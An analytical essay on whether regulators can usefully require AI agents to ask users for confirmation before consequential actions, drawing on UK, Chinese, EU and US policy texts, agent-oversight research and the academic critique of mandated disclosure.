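# Can regulators usefully mandate confirmation steps for autonomous AI agents?

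## What a confirmation step is and what would make it useful

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as sending messages, buying goods or deleting files. An agent can book a flight, whereas a chatbot can suggest one and leave the booking to the user. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes this as a shift from using tools to delegating outcomes, and warns that greater autonomy makes errors more serious.

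A confirmation step is a pause in which the agent states an intended action and waits for a person to approve or refuse it. Some agents already do this, and regulators are considering whether to require it. A person who can refuse a payment before the money leaves the account still has some control over it. But lawmakers have long made firms show people loan terms, privacy notices and medical consent forms, and people have often signed them without learning much. Confirmation requests could fail in the same way, since they are also text that somebody has to read. In June 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the CMA works with the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators, opened a call for input on AI and consumers. One of its topics, according to dig.watch's *The future of agentic AI*, was whether disclosures and consent mechanisms have a meaningful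 effect.

### A work trip, step by step

For example, an employee in London might tell an agent to book a trip to a client in Lisbon from 4 to 6 July, spend no more than £900, and let the team know. An action is consequential if it costs money, binds the user, exposes data or is hard to undo. This definition classifies the agent's steps as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Can the user undo it? | Consequential? |
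|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks up flights and hotels | Nothing to undo | No |
| Compare | Ranks the options by price and times | Nothing to undo | No, unless it reads private files to do so |
| Fill in forms | Enters names and dates, ticks or leaves boxes | Yes, until it submits the form | Depends on the boxes |
| Share passport data | Sends the passport number to the airline | No | Yes |
| Pay | Accepts the fare terms and charges the card | Sometimes, often for a fee | Yes |
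| Email colleagues | Sends the itinerary | No | Yes |

The actions at the top and bottom of the table are easy to classify. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence. Reading and retrieving are at the bottom, drafts for a person count as fully reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a research system for supervised agents, uses a rougher test, under which an action needs approval if it is irreversible or potentially harmful. Submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing sensitive data all qualify. A harmless search query does not, and in doubtful cases the agent should ask. A language model applies this test, and its yes-or-no output determines which actions the person is asked to approve. A required confirmation step could therefore fail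 before the person sees a request, if the model wrongly classifies an action as not needing approval.

The cases in the middle of the table are harder. Suppose the airline's page has a travel insurance box already ticked. The agent leaves it ticked and clicks "Continue", and the employee now has insurance. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a paper on web agents and deceptive pages, counts a consent, subscription, data sharing, add-on or purchase as a commitment even when it arises because the agent left a preselected option alone. A rule that covered only what the agent actively changed would miss the insurance.

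Reading is also hard to classify. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) groups consequential actions into four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Searching the employee's inbox for old hotel bookings is consequential under the last category, but the twelve-class scale treats it as only a read. Both positions are defensible, since reading changes nothing but does expose data to the agent and perhaps to the company that runs it. A law requiring confirmation of "consequential" actions would have to specify whether they include reading private information.

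### Where the question can fall

The employee could face a question before each action, before the consequential actions only, once for the whole plan, or at the end.

Long agent tasks often run to 30 steps, according to *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), so asking before each action would mean many requests. Most steps in a booking are as minor as opening a hotel's page. One participant in their research said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Frequent requests also risk approval fatigue, which means approving requests by reflex because there are too many of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents this as a dilemma, since too few prompts let irreversible damage through. Its remedy is to block dangerous actions outright with fixed rules, then let low-risk ones through with further rules, and send only the remainder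 to a person. For the Lisbon trip, that might leave four questions, one each for the form, the passport data, the payment and the email.

Asking a single question about the whole plan burdens the user even less. It suits what the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) calls an "operator", an agent that handles a bounded piece of work from start to finish once the user has authorised it. But before the agent has searched, the plan doesn't include a hotel, a price or the airline that will receive the passport number, so the employee approves only a list of intentions.

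"At the end" can mean just before payment or after it. If the agent fills the basket and stops before paying, the employee can see the dates and price and decide whether to pay, although the agent may already have shared the passport number. If the agent pays and then shows a receipt, there is no confirmation step, because the employee has nothing left to approve or refuse. Zhou and colleagues use "confirm-at-end" for a check after the agent has finished its run.

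Zhou and colleagues also calculated how the placement of checks affects completion time. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. The chance that *n* unchecked steps are all correct is then *p* to the power *n*; at 95 per cent per step, the chance of getting ten steps right is about 60 per cent. Waiting longer between checks means fewer interruptions, but it also makes an error more likely, gives the person more steps to search for it, and leaves the agent more work to redo. For each possible gap between two checks, Zhou and colleagues add the time to confirm to the time to find an error, correct it and repeat the later steps, weighted by the probability of each possible first error. An algorithm working backwards from the last step then picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. They tested the resulting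 schedule with 48 people supervising simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Compared with a check at the end, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

That is decent evidence that a few well-placed checks can be more convenient than one late check. It is weaker evidence about protection, for two reasons. First, the model assumes that a person who inspects a step correctly judges whether it is right, which is the point in dispute. In the preliminary study, which had eight participants, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, though two of those five concerned hotel bookings in which it was arguable what counted as wrong. Second, the model counts only the seconds spent, on the assumption that the agent can redo a faulty step, but redoing a step cannot reverse the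 disclosure of a passport number. A schedule that minimises time will put checks where the agent tends to make mistakes, whereas a regulator would presumably want them where a mistake does lasting damage.

The preliminary study also found that, in a travel task, the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July as the start date while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. If a confirmation step had taken its wording from that list, the employee could have read it carefully, approved it, and still ended up with the wrong start date.

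### Disclosures, standing authorisations and later reviews

A mandated disclosure is information that the law requires one party to give another before a decision. In the Lisbon example, it might be the airline's fare conditions or a notice that the agent's provider passes data to its partners. Like a confirmation step, a disclosure informs a decision only if someone reads the text, understands it and judges well.

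Confirmations still differ from privacy notices in several ways. A privacy notice may cover everything a firm does with personal data for years, while a confirmation concerns one act, such as sending a particular passport number to a particular airline. The notice may also appear long before anything happens, while the confirmation appears at the moment of acting. Most importantly, the confirmation blocks the act until someone answers, although a person can answer without reading the details, such as the fare conditions on a booking. An employee booking a trip knows most about it at the moment of payment, but is also most eager by then to finish.

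A standing authorisation is permission given in advance for a class of actions within limits such as amount, recipient or time. An example is "Spend up to £900 with airlines our company already uses, until Friday". Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe systems that offer the fixed choices "Always", "Once" and "Never", modelled on phone permissions. "Always" creates a standing authorisation and "Never" a standing refusal, while "Once" permits only the current action. Yan studies a similar menu of "allow", "ask" and "never", in which an "ask" rule leaves the user to decide on each covered action when it comes up.

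The right limits on an agent depend on what its user wants, so a firm can't set them well with one rule for everybody. Michael and Roesner give the example of passport details. A product-wide rule might stop an agent from sending them to any site other than a recognised airline's. That would frustrate a traveller who wants to use a specialist booking service, and would fail another who never wants the details shared. Somebody therefore has to find out what each user wants, but this doesn't settle whether asking when the agent is about to act is a good way to do it.

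In a later review, the employee reads a receipt or log after the act and objects if something is wrong. A review protects only to the extent that the act can still be reversed. If a hotel booking can be cancelled for free until Thursday, a review on Wednesday works almost as well as a confirmation would have, and it happens at a calmer moment. For the passport number, a review only tells the employee what happened.

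Some pauses belong under none of these headings. Agents often halt because they need a password or card details to continue, and Zhou and colleagues call such pauses reactive. A person who types in a card number at that point gives the agent the means to pay but may not have seen what the payment is for.

### Action bundling

Action bundling is when an agent combines several steps that used to be separate consumer decisions into one fast sequence. The DRCF raised the issue in March 2026, giving the example of a shopping agent that might, at roughly the same time, pull personal data from several sources, compare products and recommend one, accept terms and start a payment, share data with third parties for delivery, and send confirmation messages. The consumer might not experience any of these steps as a decision. The regulators ask whether consumers can tell what they are asking the agent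 to do, and at what point the agent involves them again.

The paper is a foresight exercise, expressly not presented as policy, and it describes the shopping case as a possible risk without measuring any harm. Bundling is also not wholly new. A person who clicks "Place order" on an ordinary website already accepts terms, pays and releases a home address to a courier with one click. But an agent also removes the earlier steps. An employee booking by hand would have seen the cheaper flight, noticed the insurance box and typed the passport number into a particular site. Each of those steps gave the employee a chance to stop, without anyone having to design one.

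A confirmation step artificially restores one such chance. How much it restores depends on how many decisions each question covers. If one question covers terms, payment and data sharing, the user has to accept or reject all three together. Asking about each separately lets the user decide them one by one, but causes more interruptions.

Even separate questions can miss a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete a sequence that the user had forbidden. Suppose the employee has told the agent to keep passport details away from colleagues. The agent copies the passport number into the itinerary, which is harmless while the itinerary is a private draft, and later asks whether to email the itinerary to the team. The question "Email itinerary to five colleagues?" describes the action accurately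 but doesn't mention that the itinerary contains the passport number.

### Four tests of usefulness

How useful a confirmation step is depends on how many harmful actions it stops, how many good actions it leads people to refuse, how much time it takes, and who bears the loss when a user approves an action that causes harm.

The first two need a number each. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that people approve. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted proposals that they approve. A low unsafe approval rate proves very little by itself, because an employee who refuses everything scores zero but also blocks every legitimate proposal. Someone who approves nine requests in ten at random scores 90 per cent on both measures. The gap between the two rates shows judgement, because only a person who can tell good proposals from bad ones will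 approve many of the former and few of the latter. Yan's experiment accordingly reports both harmful actions blocked and wanted actions completed, as well as the number of prompts and the total time people spent, including time setting up rules.

A little arithmetic puts the first three tests on one scale. Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *U* the unsafe approval rate and *L* the legitimate approval rate. Let *H* be the loss when a harmful action goes through, *C* the cost of refusing a wanted one, and *t* the value of the time that a question takes. Compared with letting the agent carry on, one question gains on average

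*h*(1 − *U*)*H* − (1 − *h*)(1 − *L*)*C* − *t*.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2 per cent of proposals are harmful, and that people approve 40 per cent of the harmful ones and 98 per cent of the good ones. Asking for confirmation before a payment that could lose £500 then prevents £6 of expected loss. If a wrong refusal costs £10 and each question takes 20 seconds of time worth £15 an hour, the expected cost of asking is about 28p. Asking before a search step where a mistake costs 10p prevents only about a tenth of a penny of expected loss and uses 8p of time. A question can therefore be worthwhile when the stakes are high even if people read it quite carelessly, but when the stakes are trivial, even nearly perfect readers would prevent too little loss to justify the time.

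The formula is too favorable to frequent questions in that it treats *U* as fixed. Habituation, the fall in attention to a signal as it repeats, would raise *U* with every needless prompt, so the pointless question at the search step would make the valuable one at the payment less effective.

It also leaves out who pays for a mistake. Suppose the employee approves the hotel for 9 July, which is the wrong date, and the room is non-refundable. If the provider has to cover the loss, it has a reason to write clearer questions and build an agent that picks the right date. If the provider can refuse because the employee approved the booking, it may benefit even from a confirmation step that stops no errors, since the step turns the agent's mistake into the user's decision. UK regulators have been firm that autonomy does not relieve businesses of their legal duties, and the DRCF's *Protecting people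 and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. The issue is most pressing where agents handle money. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. But a firm can comply with its general duties and still have terms that make the customer bear the loss from an approved booking, so a rule that requires confirmation would also need to settle how the user's approval affects liability.

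## What laws and regulators now ask of agents before they act

A lawmaker who wants agents to ask before acting has to decide which actions trigger the duty, which firm bears it and what the person must see before answering. Officials in China and the EU have begun to address these questions. The Chinese text, from May 2026, covers every kind of agent in very general terms. The European text, from November 2026, is much more exact, but it is still a proposal and covers only agents that make contracts for consumers.

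### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's planning commission and its industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Item 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. Users are to keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over what agents do autonomously, and agents must stay within what the user has authorised.

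Item 6 doesn't list the actions that need authorisation, so we can only guess that on the Lisbon trip the agent could search for flights by itself but would need authorisation to pay for them. Geopolitechs raises the question of whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or send emails to customers, and item 6 doesn't resolve any of these cases. It doesn't define authorisation either, which could mean approval of each payment or, arguably, a standing authorisation given three months ago. "Ultimate" authority could likewise mean a right to veto an action beforehand or to reverse it afterwards. Even a firm that wanted to comply couldn't tell from item 6 when its agent has to ask.

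Accounts of the Opinions differ on how much force they have. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions". But Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors will face filing requirements, testing and product recalls, which sounds like regulation already in force.

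Item 11 explains most of the difference. It lists filing, testing and recalls as measures for regulators to apply in sensitive sectors "in accordance with laws, regulations" and standards. For everyday entertainment and office work, it relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation. In Chinese practice, opinions of this kind guide officials, while departmental rules, such as the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, place duties on companies. The Opinions therefore do not by themselves oblige any company to ask a user for confirmation. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also called for faster progress on AI legislation, which suggests that binding rules are still to come. A Chinese company would still be unwise to ignore the Opinions, because the bodies that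 issued them also supervise it.

The regulator's own account gives mixed signals about what those later rules might contain. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official cites privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as reasons for acting, but also cites a State Council target for adoption of agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027. That target gives officials a reason to limit how often agents must stop for confirmation.

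Technical bodies have since issued more practical advice. In July 2026 the secretariat of China's cybersecurity standards committee published a practice guide on deploying and using agents, and in August Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2026), based a checklist on it. The PCPD advises organisations and individuals, for instance, to choose agents with built-in safeguards and check that the installation file is authentic. It also advises organisations to explain their use of agents in their privacy policies. The checklist is for general reference only.

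### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and add new rules for digital markets. An accompanying directive to simplify consumer rules makes targeted amendments to reduce traders' administrative burdens, according to the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The provisions on agents that commentators discuss are in Articles 3, 26 and 27 of the Act.

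Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and decide with legal effect for its user without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, adds that the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, include AI systems under human oversight. A provider therefore can't escape the rules by having the user approve every purchase. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports the law firm Bristows' view that the definition may even cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

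The duty in Article 26 falls on the trader that offers the agent to consumers. This may be a shop with its own assistant or an independent company whose agent buys from many shops. When a consumer first uses the agent, the trader must obtain an express choice between three settings:

- the consumer confirms every contract that the agent proposes;
- the consumer confirms only certain contracts, under criteria that the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
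- the agent makes contracts without any confirmation.

The trader must confirm the choice on a durable medium, such as an email, that the consumer can keep. The consumer may change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asks for approval, it must first show key information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

Article 26 requires asking consumers once how many later questions they want, and they may answer "none", so for the most part it does not require confirmation steps. The second and third settings are forms of standing authorisation. The settings resemble the "allow", "ask" and "never" options that Yan studied, but do not include "never".

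A lot then depends on the moment of first use, when the consumer has never seen the agent buy anything and has to guess how often it gets things wrong. The provider may also prefer an agent that never stops to ask, since it is smoother to use and probably sells more. Article 10 of the Act would limit how hard the provider could push for that choice. It prohibits online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it applies to every trader with an online interface. Dolejš reports that the Act's list of banned designs includes presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. A setup screen with a large button for full autonomy and the other settings in small grey print would risk breaching these rules.

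Suppose a consumer in Dublin has an agent book a holiday in Lisbon and has told it to ask about any contract above €300. Under Article 26, a €420 hotel triggers a confirmation step that shows the price and the hotel's name, but a €180 flight does not. The article doesn't require confirmation before the agent sends the passport number to the airline or emails the itinerary to friends, because neither is a contract. Travel insurance probably falls outside the article at any price, since Article 26 excludes financial services and EU consumer law generally counts insurance as one. These rules don't protect the employee who books a work trip, because EU law defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession. Of the four questions that the work trip seemed to call for (about the form, the passport data, the payment and the email), Article 26 essentially addresses only the payment.

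The recitals also state that consumers who use an agent do not waive their rights, even when the agent is fully autonomous. Consumers in the EU can normally withdraw from an online purchase of goods within 14 days, so they can return a kettle that the agent should never have ordered. That right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for fixed dates, so the confirmation step may be the consumer's only chance to catch a mistake.

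### A compulsory question for conflicted agents

Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to tell the consumer and wait for approval whenever the provider earns something by proposing a contract or has "any conflict of interest" involving the seller, as Legal 500 explains. This applies even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy.

The concern behind the clause predates the proposal. In 2024 the Commission completed a Fitness Check, a review of whether existing consumer law still worked online. The law firm Freshfields, discussing the review, pointed out that opaque selection criteria in an automated buying tool could put some suppliers at an unjustified disadvantage. Consumers could also lose out if the tool favours whichever supplier pays the most.

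Legal 500 sees the clause as a duty of loyalty in the form of a technical requirement for the product. If customers pay for the agent through a subscription, it can buy without asking, as far as they have allowed it to. If the provider earns its money from sellers instead, for example through commissions or paid placement, the agent has to ask every time it proposes a contract that involves a conflict of interest.

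This is probably the best-targeted part of the article, because a careful shopper can find the price and dates on the product page but can't discover an undisclosed commission. Yet the clause could produce many questions. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a year for a household and its provider earns a commission on 30 of them. A consumer who had asked for no questions would still get 30, each with much the same notice, and would probably give the later ones little thought.

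The clause also permits conflicts of interest that the consumer approves. For example, a provider may steer people towards a more expensive kettle because the seller pays a higher commission, as long as the provider discloses the commission and the consumer clicks "yes". The clause's more promising effect is on business models. If customers dislike the questions enough, some providers will give up commissions to offer uninterrupted shopping, and their customers will benefit without having to read disclosures. If customers barely notice the questions, providers can keep asking them and keep the commissions.

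Article 27, by contrast, eases the duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. That is sensible enough, but it shows that the Commission doesn't consider a human reader essential to every purchase.

Any breach of Article 26 would count as an unfair practice in itself, so an authority would not have to show that the missing question distorted anybody's decision. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. The rules would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based. None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after a final text enters into force.

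### Duties that leave the method open

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers human oversight of AI but does not use "agent" as a legal category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. Heavier duties apply when a system is used in an area that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants falls in such an area. An agent that answers customers and processes refunds usually does not, unless it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance, and holiday booking is not on the list.

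Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A confirmation step is one way to meet these requirements. A monitoring screen with a stop button might be another, even if the agent never waits for approval.

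Article 14 does require confirmation in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This differs a good deal from asking a consumer to click "OK", because the people confirming the match must be trained and must verify it as well as approve it.

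The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, delaying these duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in the listed high-risk areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *European Digital Compliance* (2026), an August review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the Omnibus as final. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not yet published any guidance specifically on agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably after deployment cannot currently satisfy the Act. If they are right, adding a confirmation step would not make such an agent compliant.

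UK regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority, start from the duties firms already have. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has no power to make rules itself, so its joint statement on personal agents cannot create a new duty to ask for confirmation.

The broadest existing duty in finance is the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and communicate in a way they can understand. This is close to a performance standard, a rule that sets the required result and leaves the method to the firm. A bank whose agent moves savings between accounts could try to comply through a confirmation step, a low transfer limit or a delay in which the customer can cancel. Even with a confirmation step, the bank could still be in breach if it knew that customers were approving transfers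 they did not understand. Payment law is more prescriptive, since it already requires customers to authenticate many electronic payments.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026), its two main parts would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to build an interface that outside agents can use, and require the platforms' own agents to be loyal to their users. The loyalty requirement addresses the same problem as the EU's conflict clause but is potentially stricter, because an agent that must put its user first should not recommend the worse kettle, even with a disclosure.

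American electronic-transactions statutes already allow software to form a contract that no person has reviewed. About three months before the Commission's proposal, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. According to Legal 500, the court held on the record before it that, under the federal anti-hacking statute, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The ruling doesn't decide who pays for a mistaken order. But the more readily courts attribute an agent's acts to its user, the more the user needs a way to control those acts.

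### The argument over a mandate

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, was pressing for rules on agents well before the Commission published its text. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarises his argument as a call to adapt consumer law so that it works "when machines, not humans, execute transactions". Much of consumer law protects people by requiring sellers to give them information before they buy. If an agent opens the page and places the order, the seller has given that information to software, and the buyer may have seen none of it.

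Busch now calls the two articles on agents the most innovative part of the proposal and, according to Dolejš, wants the duty to inform to stop agents from becoming "double agents". The Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work, so Busch's view is about as close to the thinking behind Article 26 as an outside commentator's gets. In the expert reactions collected in *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) welcome the Act as an important adaptation to changing digital markets, provided that authorities enforce it consistently.

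Busch gives a good argument for having rules about agents, but it supports confirmation steps less clearly. Busch shows that information may no longer reach the buyer. A confirmation step would put that information back on the buyer's screen, but the argument doesn't cover whether the buyer would take it in.

Supporters also point to the scale of the harm. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Both figures cover unfair practices across digital markets, such as subscription traps and manipulative design, so they are of little help in estimating how much a question from a shopping agent would save.

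Industry groups argue that Europe already has enough law. More than a year before the proposal appeared, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, wrote that "there is no absence of rules" and warned that a general duty of "fairness by design", which BEUC wants, would create vague standards. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, complains of more bureaucracy and asks authorities to enforce existing laws more firmly. Online retailers object to undefined legal terms. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), a lawyer for the German e-commerce association gives the example of advertisers who would have to prove they did not know that a target group included vulnerable customers.

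These complaints are mostly about the Act as a whole and apply rather poorly to Article 26. The three settings it names are very specific for consumer law, and a company can quickly check whether its agent offers them. "Any conflict of interest" is much less specific. If another part of a provider's business sells advertising space to a retailer, it is unclear whether the provider has a conflict every time its agent buys from that retailer. The industry's complaints are also in some tension with each other, since the usual alternative to detailed rules is a broad principle, and DIGITALEUROPE calls broad principles vague.

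Others want the Act to be stricter. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The paper criticizes Article 17, which largely requires companies to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable such features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made consent so tedious that people came to resent the law itself.

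Domínguez de Olazábal leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis, but the same criticism applies to Article 26, which also gives people a setting and relies on them to choose it well. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves open whether the proposal would give a high level of protection where AI agents are involved.

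Of the texts on agents discussed here, only the Digital Fairness Act proposal would clearly require that the consumer be asked anything. It would require one question about settings at first use and another before each contract involving a conflict of interest, but neither requirement is law yet. The only confirmation requirement in these texts that lawmakers have already adopted is the AI Act's two-person check of biometric matches.

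## The argument that mandated disclosure fails, and how far it applies to confirmations

The European proposal relies on consumers to read what a shopping agent shows them before they approve a contract. For decades, lawmakers have relied on consumers to read disclosures, and two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue that the results have been dismal. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) collects several hundred disclosure statutes from three American states and surveys the research on whether such laws work. They published the final article in 2011 and followed it with a book in 2014.

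Doubts about mandated disclosure predate Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Howland, in *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad*, recalls that William O. Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, thought many investors could not understand a balance sheet and others were too keen on a quick profit to care. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's contribution was to treat loan terms, consent forms, privacy notices and many other texts as one method of regulation, and to argue that the method itself is at fault.

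### The argument in five premises

1. Lawmakers find disclosure cheap and politically easy, so they mandate it often and rarely cut it back.
2. Firms comply with the letter of a mandate and tend to write long texts.
3. Most people lack the time, the literacy or the wish to use those texts.
4. Every notice competes with all the others for the same limited attention.
5. Disclosure can do harm, partly by taking the place of better rules.

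Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that better drafting can't rescue the method and that lawmakers should stop relying on it.

The political premise explains why a failing method survives. A disclosure law costs the government almost nothing, and the firm that was withholding information seems to pay for it. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes American lenders state their interest rates and fees, passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. Companies rarely fight such laws hard because, as *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) observes, they would rather disclose than face other regulation. When a disclosure law fails, lawmakers can blame the wording and add to it, so the failure doesn't discredit the method. Decades of loan disclosures did not prevent the American mortgage crisis of the late 2000s, and Congress responded in part by requiring lenders to disclose a new version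 of the annual percentage rate.

Even a willing firm then struggles to make its disclosures useful. A doctor who must mention whatever a reasonable patient would find significant has to choose among more than 20 possible side effects of aspirin, and the safe course is to list them all. A firm that would rather not disclose something can describe it in flattering words. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen doctors' behaviour. More often they presented the payments as rewards for better care.

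To use a disclosure, a reader has to find it, understand it, remember it and work out what it means for the decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite an estimate that well over 40 million American adults were functionally illiterate, but they also doubt that good readers want to do this work. They argue that people facing an unfamiliar choice mostly look for advice. For example, people ask a friend which plumber to call, or let the insurance agent recommend a policy.

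Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the competition between notices their "trump" card. They distinguish overload, which is too much information in one notice, from accumulation, which is too many notices. To illustrate accumulation, they invent Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he meets in a day. Chris reads the sticker on his toaster's cord, the towing company's form, a news site's 3,350-word terms and a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice, and doesn't get to the evening's football game until midway through the third quarter. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, their summary of the book in The Regulatory Review, uses the example of home loans. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a much clearer mortgage form, which scored well in laboratory tests. But borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they complete a mortgage, and no single agency can reduce the number.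 Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture on which each lawmaker grazes a few more animals.

Critics of mandated disclosure argue that it can cause harm. A nurse who spends ten minutes on privacy forms has ten minutes less to explain how to take a medicine. A court may treat a signed form as proof that a harsh term wasn't hidden, and so decline to strike out the term. Lawmakers who have mandated a disclosure may think they have solved the problem.

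### Disclosures that changed firms

In 2015 The Regulatory Review, an online publication about regulation, ran a series of essays on the book, and several contributors pointed to disclosures that seem to work. Ginger Jin, who has done research on disclosure, argued that a disclosure can succeed even if consumers make little use of it. After Medicare, the American health insurance programme, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the badly rated centres, although the ratings didn't change the overall number of patients the centres treated. When water utilities had to tell customers about contaminants, large utilities cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent, even though their customers could hardly switch to another supply. Jin's explanation is that firms fear looking bad and can no longer claim ignorance of a problem.

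Another contributor to The Regulatory Review added fuel economy labels and greenhouse gas reporting to the list of successes, and asked whether Ben-Shahar and Schneider would also abolish passports and tax returns, which require people to disclose information.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied to supporters of disclosure, whom they call "disclosurites", in *Response to Disclosurites* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). They object only to laws that make one party to a transaction inform the other so that the other can decide well, and not to requirements for passports or tax returns. They regard the successes of disclosure laws as few and modest compared with the failures. They also reject the popular remedy of shorter, simpler notices, which they say has made almost no difference in a generation of attempts. Ryan Bubb, a law professor who reviewed their book in 2015, thought it did not fully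 engage with behavioural research on other designs.

The narrower claim deals with the tax returns, but it doesn't really answer Jin. The dialysis ratings gave patients information for choosing a centre, but they appear to have saved lives by making centres worry about ratings that everybody could see. Confirmation steps mostly can't work this way, because a confirmation appears on one person's screen, where no journalist, rival or future customer will compare it with anything. A regulator could publish how often each provider's users refuse its agent's proposals, but any benefit would then come from the published figures rather than the confirmations.

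### How much success is enough?

Richard Craswell, a Stanford law professor who once worked for the Federal Trade Commission, agrees with roughly 85 per cent of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but objects that they never state what would count as success. His *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment on a parcel advertisement. UPS truthfully advertised that its delivery by 10:30 the next morning cost three dollars less than Federal Express's. Of those who saw the advertisement, 37 per cent wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. When a small-print line limited the comparison to 10:30 delivery, this fell to 29 per cent, but the share who correctly understood the 10:30 comparison also fell, from 47 to 33 per cent.

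Whether the small print succeeded depends on how much each mistake harms the person who makes it. Craswell would count an eight-point improvement as a success if the false belief concerned a drug's fatal side effect, and perhaps as a failure if it concerned something trivial.

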